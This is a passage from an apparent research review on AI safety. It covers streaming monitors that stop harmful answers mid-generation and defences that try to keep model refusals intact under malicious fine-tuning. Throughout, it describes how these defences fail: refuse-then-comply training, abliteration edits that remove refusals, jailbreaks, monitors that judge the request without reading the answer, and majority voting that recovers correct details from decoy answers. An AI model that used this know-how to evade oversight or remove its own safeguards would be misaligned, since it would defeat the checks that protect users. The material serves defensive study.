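L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_answer + β L_logic

The weights α and β balance the three terms. The last term penalises contradictions, since a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If c_answer is the predicted probability that the answer is harmful, and c_token is the highest score of any token in it, then

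L_logic = −log(1 − c_answer + c_answer × c_token)

Suppose the monitor assigns a probability of 1 that an answer is harmful (c_answer = 1). The penalty is 2.3 if the highest token score is 0.1, and about 0.1 if the highest score is 0.9.

The monitor counts the tokens it classifies as harmful and stops the answer when the count reaches k. With a larger k, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more harm. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

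The largest version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. A model of the same size trained only on finished answers stopped 36.8% of harmless answers when applied to unfinished text, so a provider can't simply run an ordinary filter early.

The monitor stopped harmful answers after reading 18% of the text on average. This figure is measured from the start of the answer, so it doesn't show how soon the monitor acts after the harm begins. Harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so if the harm began with the first word, a user would see roughly 75 words of it.

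The Qwen team used a different method to find where harm begins. For the streaming version of its Qwen3Guard monitor, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team had several language models continue each answer from every token. It placed the start of the harm at the first token that met two conditions:

- At least 85% of the continuations were harmful or controversial.
- A judge found the text so far harmful, without guessing what would come next.

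The judge is needed because models sometimes follow a harmless beginning with harmful text. Every token from that point on counts as harmful in training.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer when it labels two tokens in a row as harmful, so that one mislabelled token doesn't stop the answer. In a test on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, the first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder. In a set of 569 of these, the monitor detected the harm within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

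Monitors are somewhat less accurate when they read an answer as it is being written. Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was about two points lower than that of the version for finished answers.

### Forecasting harm

A monitor can also try to predict harm before it appears. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful an answer is likely to become. For a request x and the first t tokens of an answer, the quantity to predict is

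V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = E[harm of the finished answer | x, y₁ … yₜ]

To estimate this average, the team had four ordinary Llama and Qwen models write four continuations each, then scored the 16 finished answers with Qwen3Guard. If 12 answers scored 1 and four scored 0, the training target would be 0.75.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter versions on the same 813 harmful answers. "On time" means the monitor flagged the answer by the end of the first harmful sentence. The false alarms come from a separate set of harmless answers to requests that sound dangerous.

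| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of 16 scores | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest of 16 scores | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest of 16 scores | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The forecasting monitor did slightly better than Qwen3Guard-Stream at about the same false alarm rate. Training it on the worst continuation made it quicker to act but caused more false alarms.

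These rates are weak evidence about late harm. In 91% of the examples, harm begins in the first sentence of the answer, which leaves only about 73 answers where it begins later. StreamGuard missed about 40 answers in total. If all of them were among those 73, it would have missed 55% of late harm with the same overall score. Flags that come too early also count as on time, so a monitor that flagged every answer at its first token would score 100%.

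Forecasting may help less against a refuse-then-comply model. The ordinary models that wrote the continuations usually keep refusing once they start, so StreamGuard should learn that an opening refusal means low risk. That forecast is wrong for a model trained to comply after refusing. StreamGuard could still flag the harmful text when it appears, but not in advance.

### Judging the request instead of the answer

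Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (November 2026) showed in *HaloGuard 2.0* that a monitor can flag harmful answers without properly reading them. They had trained a small streaming monitor on 478,532 answers, including 144,721 harmful ones. Only 3,122 of the harmful answers, or 2.2%, contained any safe text before the harm. The models that wrote the rest had little safety training and started complying at once. With data like this, a monitor can learn to flag an answer at its first token because the request looks dangerous.

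To test for this shortcut, the team wrote 332 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe, so a monitor can tell them apart only by reading them.

| Monitor's verdict | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags only the harmful answer (correct) | 13.9% |
| Flags both answers | 45.8% |
| Flags neither answer | 40.4% |
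| Flags only the safe answer | 0% |

The monitor gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs, which suggests that it was mostly judging the request. Its first flag on the harmful answers also came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. Lenin and colleagues treat the fact that it got 0% of pairs backwards as a sign of the same shortcut, since a monitor that read the answers would sometimes make that mistake. This is weaker evidence, because a monitor that ignored the answers would give both the same verdict every time. This one separated 46 pairs and got all of them right, so it must have used the answers a little.

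Li and colleagues found that harmful words are spread evenly through the answers in their dataset, and they argue that this keeps a monitor from relying on position. But the even spread doesn't show how often harm begins late, because answers that are harmful throughout would also produce it.

The shortcut can't fully explain their results, though. In their dataset, a rule that flagged every answer to a harmful request would catch 98.8% of harmful answers, but it would also flag 37.5% of harmless ones, while the monitor flagged only 2.3%. The monitor must therefore have used the answers as well, although it may have needed only to detect whether they opened by refusing or complying. The paper does describe the monitor catching one answer that turned harmful late, first condemning poaching and then offering a guide to it.

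### Training on matched answers

Lenin and colleagues corrected their monitor by training it on 106,043 further answers, about half of them harmful. Each safe answer had a harmful counterpart to the same request, with similar wording and length. Of the harmful answers, 51.2% began with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The team generated the safe and harmful parts separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. They gave the tokens around that point three times the usual weight in training.

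An earlier attempt shows why the pairs had to match so closely. The team added 19,033 borderline answers labelled as safe, without harmful counterparts. This halved the false alarm rate, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the monitor started to treat whole topics as safe.

In the other attempt, different models wrote the safe and harmful answers. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average score on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The monitor had probably learned partly to recognise which model wrote each answer. The team then had the same model write both answers in a pair.

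The final monitor averages the weights of the original and corrected versions. Its average F1 on the six benchmarks was 83.6, up from 72.8 for the original. It missed 19.5% of harmful answers, down from 30.2%, and flagged 14.3% of harmless answers, down from 23.0%. It also outperformed the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which is five times its size and scored 81.0.

The benchmark scores are probably somewhat too high because the team designed the corrective data partly around the original monitor's mistakes on those same benchmarks, though it excluded the test answers and close copies of them from that data. The team also used the benchmarks to choose the flagging thresholds, but a check on held-out halves gave nearly the same score (83.3).

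A false alarm rate of 14.3% would be a serious problem for a provider whose models seldom give harmful answers. In the collection from Mishra and colleagues, 3.66% of answers were harmful. If HaloGuard's error rates applied there, the share of stopped answers that were actually harmful would be

(0.0366 × 0.805) / (0.0366 × 0.805 + 0.9634 × 0.143) = 0.18

More than four in five interruptions would stop a harmless answer. That share should be lower in practice, because ordinary traffic is easier to judge than these benchmarks, but a provider would need to measure it.

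Averaging the weights also undid part of the correction. In an earlier round of training, the corrected version alone detected 72.6% of the turns to harm in the matched pairs, while the average of the two versions detected 47.6%. But the corrected version had a lower benchmark score (76.3 versus 81.0), because its scores for safe and harmful answers were too close together for a single threshold to separate them well. Lenin and colleagues suggest that a provider more concerned with catching harm early could give the corrected version more weight. This would also suit a provider worried about refuse-then-comply attacks.

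An earlier version of the monitor missed harmful answers that opened with just one sentence of refusal. The training data now include answers that refuse and then comply, and the team tests for this weakness every week. The team doesn't report a separate detection rate for such answers, so it's unclear how well the fix works.

### How much of an answer a monitor needs

Mishra and colleagues measured how soon a classifier can recognise a harmful answer. They trained five classifiers on full answers and then showed them only the beginning of each test answer. Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.036 for random guessing on this test set.

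The best classifier, the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, scored 0.052 on the request alone and 0.885 with the full answer, so its score depended almost entirely on the answer. The other four scored 0.38 to 0.51 on the request alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the full answer. After reading 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer scores. For four of the five, most of the improvement came within the first 10% of the answer.

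The dataset also shows that a provider would lose many good answers by judging requests alone. About 53% of the requests were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% led any of the seven models to give a harmful answer. Of the 509 requests that did, 18 got a harmful answer from all seven.

The seven models were ordinary models, which usually show in their first words whether they will refuse or comply. The result therefore supports starting to monitor early, but not stopping after the first third of the answer. A refuse-then-comply model would look safe during its refusal, so a monitor that stopped before the refusal ended would miss the harm that followed.

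### Using the model as its own monitor

*Any-Depth Alignment* describes a way to make a model check its own answer as it writes. A chat template uses a marker to show where the assistant's answer begins, and safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests right after this marker. If the provider inserts the marker again partway through an answer, the model returns to the point where it is most likely to refuse, now with the harmful text in its context.

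The method has two versions. In the rethinking version, the provider copies the unfinished answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the provider stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original answer continues.

The probe version reads the model's hidden state at the inserted marker and uses it to classify the answer as harmful or not, without generating any text. On validation data, these probes were more than 99.5% accurate and consistently better than probes that read the last token of the answer itself.

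The table compares both versions with two separate filters. The second column shows how often each method stopped Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens in the paper's deep-prefill test, across four benchmarks. The last two columns show how often each method flagged harmless work.

| Method | Harmful answers stopped | Seven ordinary benchmarks | Harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
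| Rethinking | 79.2% to 93.6% | 0% to 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0% to 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0% to 94.9% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6% to 99.6% | 0% to 3.1% | 8.6% |

The probe stopped nearly every harmful answer in models from several families, even after 2,500 harmful tokens. Rethinking depends on how well aligned the model is. It did poorly on a DeepSeek reasoning model, although the probe could still detect harm in that model's hidden states. On Claude Sonnet 4, whose hidden states aren't available to outsiders, an approximate version of rethinking restored refusals in at least 90% of cases.

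The low false alarm rates include only the answers that the added check flagged, not Gemma's own needless refusals, which a monitor does not reduce.

These tests measure whether a method still works deep into a harmful answer, not whether it catches harm that begins late. The test answers were harmful from the start, so at 500 tokens the probe had a lot of harmful text to use. In a refuse-then-comply answer, it would have a refusal and perhaps only a few harmful tokens.

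The probe may also have had an advantage in the deep-prefill test. Its harmful training examples came from the same jailbroken GPT model that wrote the test answers, while its harmless examples came from other sources, so it could have learned to recognise that model's style. Style can't fully explain the probe's performance, though, because it also worked on other models' text. Against four kinds of jailbreak, it lowered the average ASR from 76.5% to 2.0% on Gemma-2-9B and from 95.0% to 5.0% on Qwen2.5-7B.

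### Monitoring a model after fine-tuning

The probe withstood fine-tuning well in the prefilling tests. After 1,000 training steps on the harmless Alpaca dataset, it still stopped more than 99% of answers that began with 100 harmful tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it stopped about 90% of these answers on Gemma-2-9B and nearly all on Llama-2-7B.

It did less well when the fine-tuned models also faced jailbreaks. On Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the success rate of one jailbreak, AutoDAN, from 2% to 50%. After harmful fine-tuning, no jailbreak succeeded more than 20% of the time on either model. *Any-Depth Alignment* describes the success rates as low throughout, which understates AutoDAN's success on Gemma after the Alpaca training.

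However, the 50% figure may overstate how much harm got through, because the test counted every answer the probe never flagged as a successful attack, even if it was a harmless digression.

Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change a separate monitor's weights, but the monitor can still fail if the fine-tuned model writes in a way the monitor hasn't learned to recognise. A probe reads the main model's hidden states, which fine-tuning does change. The frozen-probe study found that benign fine-tuning can weaken the harm signal just before an answer begins, so a provider should retest its probe on every fine-tuned model.

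### Who can rely on a monitor

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can put a monitor between the model and the user. A customer who fine-tunes the model through the provider's service can't switch the monitor off. A company that runs an open-weight model for the public can use a monitor in the same way, as long as it controls the servers.

Monitoring need not be too slow to be practical. HaloGuard took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when it monitored 64 answers at once. Any-Depth Alignment's probe took about 25 milliseconds per check, regardless of the answer's length, because it reused computation the model had already done, whereas a conventional filter took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer.

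The provider also has to decide how much harmful text a user may see before the monitor acts. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text if even a small leak would be unacceptable. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, holding back 20 tokens delays the answer by 0.4 seconds and hides any harm that the monitor flags within those 20 tokens.

Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out a streaming monitor, as they could any other output filter. They can skip Any-Depth Alignment's checks just as easily, because those checks are in the software that runs the model, not in its weights.

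## Which defences survive an attacker who trains the model further?

Defences meant to make refusals permanent usually withstand the attack their designers expected but weaken when the attacker changes the data or the method. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start has worked better, though only for the subjects the developer leaves out.

A defence built into the model before release can protect both open-weight and closed models, but a defence that acts while a customer trains the model, like the constraint on the first few tokens, is useful only to a provider that runs the training.

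### Simulating one step of an attack

Vaccine (2024) and Booster (2025) both disturb the model during safety training so that its refusals will withstand later changes. Vaccine disturbs the hidden states while the model learns to refuse. Booster simulates a single step of harmful training and tries to make that step achieve as little as possible. As Nguyen, Le and colleagues explain in *Antibody* (2026), Booster in effect minimises

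L_refuse(θ) + λ [L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′)], where θ′ = θ − ρ g / ‖g‖

L_refuse is the loss on refusals of harmful requests, and L_harm is the loss on harmful answers to them. The gradient of L_harm is g, so θ′ is the weights after one harmful step of length ρ. The bracket is the amount by which that step lowers L_harm, which measures how much the step helps an attacker. A drop from 3.0 to 2.4, for example, gives 0.6. Booster trains the model towards weights from which the same step would lower L_harm only slightly, say from 3.0 to 2.9, and λ sets the weight of this goal relative to learning to refuse.

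Nguyen and colleagues applied ordinary safety training, Vaccine or Booster to Llama-2-7B, then trained adapters on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest maths problems. A moderation model then flagged 23.9% of answers to harmful requests with ordinary safety training, 23.6% with Vaccine and 9.1% with Booster. Booster didn't make the model less useful here, since maths accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 10.9% with ordinary safety training.

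The advantage disappeared when the attacker could change all the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B with 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning. The attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was 56.0% after ordinary safety training, 57.4% with Booster and 72.6% with Vaccine. Simulating one step seems to prepare a model poorly for an attack of that length.

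### Simulating hundreds of steps

PATCHER, a method from the same June 2026 paper, simulates much longer attacks. An earlier method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), also simulates attacks of many steps, but it runs a new one for every update of the defended model, which takes too much compute as the attacks get longer. PATCHER runs one attack and uses the result for many updates.

Each round has two stages. First, the developer copies the model and trains the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps. Subtracting the original weights θ from the copy's weights gives the attack vector, δ, which records everything the attack changed. The developer then discards the copy and trains the original model on refusals for 1,000 steps, minimising

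α L_refuse(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_refuse(θ)

The first term is small if the model still refuses after someone adds the attack vector to its weights. The second is small if the model refuses in its normal state. With α at 0.5, both count equally. The developer repeats the round 15 times, attacking the improved model each time.

A theorem explains why the length of the simulated attack matters. Ideally, each update would follow the gradient of the refusal loss after the real attack, which the developer can't know. The relative error of PATCHER's substitute is at most

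η [M₋ T_real + M₊ G (T_real − T_sim)] + terms of order η²

where η is the learning rate, T_real and T_sim are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the harmful and refusal losses curve, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the refusal gradient. The second term in the brackets vanishes when the two attacks are equally long. The first remains, because PATCHER ignores how the path of an attack depends on the weights it starts from.

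The theorem assumes that both attacks use plain gradient descent and the same harmful data. The experiments used a different optimiser and different data, so the bound motivates the method but does not guarantee its results. As the bound predicts, simulating more steps gave more protection, but the gains levelled off. Simulating 50 steps gave little protection, 300 gave much more, and longer simulations added little.

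Reusing the attack vector saves computation but makes the model somewhat less safe. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 8.8% when the developer renewed the vector every 200 updates, 11.0% at every 500 updates, and 18.2% at every 1,000, the setting used for the main results.

The table compares PATCHER with ordinary safety training on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The defence used harmful examples from BeaverTails, a large set of harmful questions and answers. The attacks used either different BeaverTails examples or examples from two other datasets.

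| Harmful data in the attack | AdvBench, ordinary | AdvBench, PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary | HEx-PHI, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% | 58.6% | 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 57.3% |

PATCHER worked well when the attacker's data resembled the developer's, but much less well otherwise. Attackers choose their own data, so the last row is probably a better guide to open-weight models than the first. The defence was also weaker on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, where the BeaverTails attack succeeded on 56.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 90.7% after ordinary safety training.

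The size of PATCHER's benefit depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3-Max, the judge for the main results, the average ASR over three benchmarks in the BeaverTails attack was 51% after ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER, a relative reduction of 59%. With four other judges, the rate was 14% to 22% after ordinary safety training and 10% to 17% with PATCHER, a relative reduction of 22% to 27%. PATCHER wins under every judge, as the paper concludes, but its relative reduction is less than half as large under the other four. One student agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max, labelling as harmful 74% to 81% of the answers it flagged, so the other judges may simply have a higher threshold for harm. The comparison would still be biased if Qwen3-Max made more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

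The paper also tested the defence against attackers who know about it. Changing ordinary training settings or the training objective weakened the defence, and one adapter-tuning attack raised the attack success rate above 60%.

PATCHER takes about 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.6 times if both stages run in parallel. The defended model learned new tasks well through full fine-tuning, but its maths accuracy reached only 17% to 20% with adapter tuning, compared with 30% with full fine-tuning. The paper suggests that training a model to be insensitive to small changes in its weights may also make it less responsive to the small changes adapters make. Many honest customers use adapters, so this could be a serious drawback.

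### Scrambling harmful representations

RepNoise doesn't simulate any attack. It tries to remove the information about harmful text that ordinary safety training leaves in the model. To do this, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, minimise

L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harm

The first term, the ordinary loss on harmless text, preserves the model's abilities. Subtracting L_harm makes harmful answers less probable. L_noise measures how far the hidden states for harmful text are from random noise. If they were pure noise, they would contain no information about the text for later training to recover.

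The noise term was essential. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three strengths, and a classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.05 before the attacks and 0.47 to 0.74 afterwards. After the same attacks, the defended model scored 0.08 to 0.13 with the noise term and 0.26 to 0.77 without it. A model defended with Vaccine, which they also tested, scored 0.28 to 0.76.

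These scores measure how harmful an answer sounds more than what the model knows. A control model, trained from random weights on the same data, scored 0.82 to 0.86 after 10,000 examples. This was higher than the attacked chat model's score, even though the control had no other training.

RepNoise has to change the network's early layers to work. When Rosati and colleagues froze the lowest ten layers during the defence, the attacked model scored 0.72 or 0.73, as if it had no defence. They call an effective defence "deep", meaning that it extends across the network's layers. Deep alignment can also mean that a model refuses even after a harmful answer has begun, but this is a different property, and a model could have either one without the other.

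The defence had little effect on the model's usefulness. Scores on seven standard benchmarks moved by at most two points out of 100, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. It also resisted training on categories of harm that the team had left out of the defence, with scores of at most 0.14.

But those categories came from the same dataset as the rest. Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise can fail when the attacker trains on a different set of harmful questions, such as HEx-PHI, or trains harder. The method also needs matching safe and harmful answers, which makes its data more expensive to collect.

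### Giving suspect examples less weight

A provider that runs the training can look at each of a customer's examples and decide how much the model should learn from it. Antibody does this with the aligned model's own preferences. For a request x with the customer's answer y, it computes a score

r = log [p(y | x) / p(refusal | x)]

where the refusal is a stock one. An aligned model should find a refusal more probable than a harmful answer, which gives a low score, and less probable than a good answer to a harmless request, which gives a high one. Training processes examples in small batches, and each example's weight depends on how its score compares with the others in its batch:

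wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in score. If τ is 1 and a batch has three examples that score 2 and a suspect one that scores −2, the suspect example gets a weight of 0.6% and the others get 33% each. Ordinary training would give each example 25%.

The weights on training examples are useful only while the model can still distinguish harmful examples from safe ones, and they change as the model learns. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prepare the model in two ways before the customer's training begins. They flatten the loss on harmful data, as Booster does, but adjust the strength of the flattening term at each step. They also train the model to continue refusing after a simulated training step on harmful data, so that harmful examples still receive low scores.

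The table shows the effect of adding each part for Llama-2-7B, with the same mixture of maths and harmful examples as in the Booster comparison.

| Method | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flat harmful loss | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Flat harmful loss and weights | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| All three parts (Antibody) | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The weights reduced the accuracy gain from the flatter loss, but the result was still better than ordinary training. On Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the full method kept harmful answers below 1%.

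Antibody did much worse when the customer's task was general instruction-following. On AlpacaEval data, 24.2% of answers were harmful with Antibody, compared with 39.5% after ordinary training and 11.4% with Lisa, an older method that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples. Nguyen and colleagues overlook this result when they call Antibody the only method that both defends successfully and adapts to the various tasks. The result comes from a single run, but general instruction data is also the kind that weakens refusals most in benign fine-tuning.

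The formula is also limited because the weights in a batch always add up to 1, so an example counts for less only if the others look safer. In a wholly harmful dataset, the average weight would be the same as in ordinary training, and only the preparation beforehand would offer any protection. The main tests used datasets with at most 25% harmful examples. A provider's content filter would be more likely to catch a dataset with a higher share, so the filter and this defence could complement each other.

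### Removing refusals without training

An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to train the model. Direct editing changes the weights so that parts of the network can no longer produce any output along the refusal direction, the internal signal linked to refusing. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that this takes minutes on consumer hardware, and that edited versions of nearly every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release.

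*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tests this edit on models with defences against fine-tuning, mainly TAR and SEAM. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions, so that harmful training damages the model's general abilities. The table gives the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after the edit.

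| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against this kind of edit on two of the three benchmarks, because the edit never follows the harmful gradient and so doesn't trigger the damage that SEAM sets up. Prefilling an agreeing phrase was much less effective than the edit, raising the attack success rate by at most ten percentage points on these models.

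TAR appears to do better, but the paper reports two sets of results for it that should match and don't. TAR's ASR is 33% on HarmBench and 62% on AdvBench in the first set, but 77% and 68% in the second. TAR also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%.

The rates after the edit are also based on many attempts per request. Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any version gave a harmful answer, which also gave the judge 96 chances to wrongly label an answer harmful. With a single version, chosen by its results on other requests, the ASR against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. Against TAR, it was 6%, 30% and 40%, respectively. With five versions, the ASR against SEAM on HarmBench reached 90%, so the edit is a serious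 attack even with only a few attempts.

Kuo and colleagues then tested five defences against ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The attack success rate on BeaverTails was 76.6% with no added defence, 75.8% with RepNoise, 73.4% with SEAM, 71.8% with Booster, 56.8% with Vaccine and 50.4% with TAR. RepNoise made almost no difference here, although it had nearly stopped the attacks tested in its own paper.

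These rankings conflict with the PATCHER experiments, where TAR was by far the worst method. Its ASR on the BeaverTails benchmark was 79.6%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary safety training. The two teams used different models, and Kuo and colleagues trained TAR for 750 updates while the PATCHER team used 250. The PATCHER team also started from models with no safety training, whereas Kuo and colleagues started from chat models that already refused harmful requests. A defence this sensitive to its setup is hard for developers to rely on.

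Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) to resist the edit, which is often called abliteration. ART simulates the edit during training and makes harmful answers less probable in the edited model. In the same tests, ART lowered the edit's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded 76.8% of the time. With ART and TAR combined, the edit succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. On a small Gemma model, ART alone raised needless refusals of ordinary instructions from 0% to 11%.

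Resistance to one way of removing refusals evidently doesn't carry over to another. Kuo and colleagues argue that this will remain true as long as defences hide harmful knowledge instead of removing it from the model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can prevent a model from learning dangerous facts by removing them from the pretraining data. An attacker who then removes the refusals gets a model that answers but has less of this knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons.

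They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages. The first searches every document for blocklisted terms and keeps any document with fewer than two, which was about 92% of the pretraining data. The second, a small classifier, processes the remaining documents and removes those it labels dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training because the classifier processed so few documents.

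The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocked terms, which is 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version uses the classifier in the last phase of training, when the text is more specialised. In that phase, the weaker version removes about 5% of the documents and the strictest removes 9.4%.

The filtered models did poorly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on text about such threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred steps. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

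This is stronger evidence of lasting protection than exists for the refusal-based defences, but the test measures what a model knows rather than whether it refuses, and the team left out the usual chat training. A filtered model could still have a high ASR if it answered every harmful request confidently but wrongly. An attacker with enough of the missing text could also train the model on it, though that attacker would already have the information.

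Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. But none of the tested defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

The approach suits subjects where the danger lies in specialised facts. It is less useful against harassment or simple fraud, because a model needs little more than ordinary language to help with those. Filtering out a twelfth of all documents by vocabulary must also remove some legitimate biology, so a test of unrelated abilities won't show everything the model loses. Developers also have to choose this approach before pretraining, so it can't protect models that already exist.

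### Wrong answers after an attack

Russinovich's method, published in August 2026, is designed on the assumption that attackers will remove a model's refusals, and is meant to make the resulting answers unreliable. A model with this defence normally refuses harmful requests. After someone edits out its refusals, it gives fluent answers in which an important detail is often wrong, and nothing marks the error.

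The model learns this behaviour through a simulated attack. Let A(θ) be the model with its refusals edited out. The first stage of training minimises

−log p(decoy | x; A(θ)) − log p(refusal | x; θ) + 2 D

The first term makes the edited model produce a decoy, a harmful-looking answer with one critical detail changed. The second term keeps the normal model refusing. D, the KL divergence between the new model and the original on harmless requests, discourages other changes. In the second stage, the developer samples answers from the edited model and trains it to prefer those with fatal flaws over those that would work.

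An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that a behaviour can depend on the edit. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write the marker while the simulated edit was in place. The model then wrote it in 0.55% of answers in its normal state and 99.98% after a real edit. A model that learned the marker without the simulated edit wrote it in 78.31% of answers before the edit and 0.14% after.

Eight models received the full defence, and seven met the criteria that Russinovich had set in advance. After a fresh edit of these seven, a judge found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models with the same kind of edit. Refusal rates in the normal state stayed within two points of the original models' rates. Accuracy on maths problems fell by no more than two points, though a few models became slightly less accurate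 about legitimate laboratory protocols.

ASR would not capture this effect, because a judge that checks only for compliance would count nearly every answer from the attacked models as a success. The evaluation has to check whether the answers are correct.

Judgements of correctness are also uncertain. One expert confirmed about 86% of the fatal flaws the judge reported, but also found flaws in many answers the judge had passed, including answers from undefended models. Adjusting for the expert's labels roughly halved the estimated benefit.

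An attacker can also ask the same question many times and combine the answers. With 64 answers per request, a majority vote on each detail gave a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests (8.3%) on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 (62.5%) on Qwen3.5-27B. The samples are small, but the defence plainly failed on Qwen3.5-27B.

Further training weakened the defence by different amounts, depending on what information it added. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B after the edit.

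| Model | Answers with a fatal flaw | Critical details correct |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20% | 52% |
| Defended | 83% | 16% |
| Defended, then fine-tuned on harmless data | 42% | 16% |
| Defended, then fine-tuned on another model's harmful answers | 30% | 38% |

Training on harmless data halved the share of fatally flawed answers but didn't make the details more accurate. The model mostly replaced wrong details with vague ones or left them out. Training on harmful answers from another model restored some correct details, even though nobody had checked those answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance removed the refusals but left fatal flaws in more than half of the answers, because the reward didn't depend on accuracy.

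A wrong answer can still be unsafe. The judge found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed outputs from undefended models. People who download an edited model without knowing about the defence could also be misled. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says a release would need a clear warning. The defence has no effect on jailbreaks that don't change the weights, and it is pointless if the original model is public, since an attacker can use that instead.

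### Refuse-then-comply training

The main experiments on these defences test harmful fine-tuning, mixtures of harmful and ordinary data, reinforcement learning or direct editing, but not refuse-then-comply training. The closest test is by Rosati and colleagues, who report that RepNoise can mitigate two of the older attacks that use no openly harmful data: benign fine-tuning and the obedient character. But both of those mainly remove the opening refusal, which refuse-then-comply training keeps.

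Antibody's weights would probably not help much, because a refuse-then-comply dataset contains no harmful examples. An odd opening might lower an example's score, but if every example in a batch had one, the weights in that batch would stay about equal.

Booster and PATCHER simulate training on harmful answers, so their protection would have to carry over to a different kind of data. PATCHER's results with Toxic-DPO are not encouraging on this point. PATCHER also trains the model to begin with a refusal after an attack, but a refuse-then-comply model already does that, and it is unknown whether the model would finish the refusal. Adding recovery examples to the safety data might help.

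Russinovich's decoys appear when an edit removes the refusal signal. A refuse-then-comply attack may leave that signal largely in place, and the model could then give its real answer after refusing. Data filtering should be the defence least affected by this attack, because a model can't reveal a dangerous fact it never learned.

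## What should research on unalignment attacks study next?

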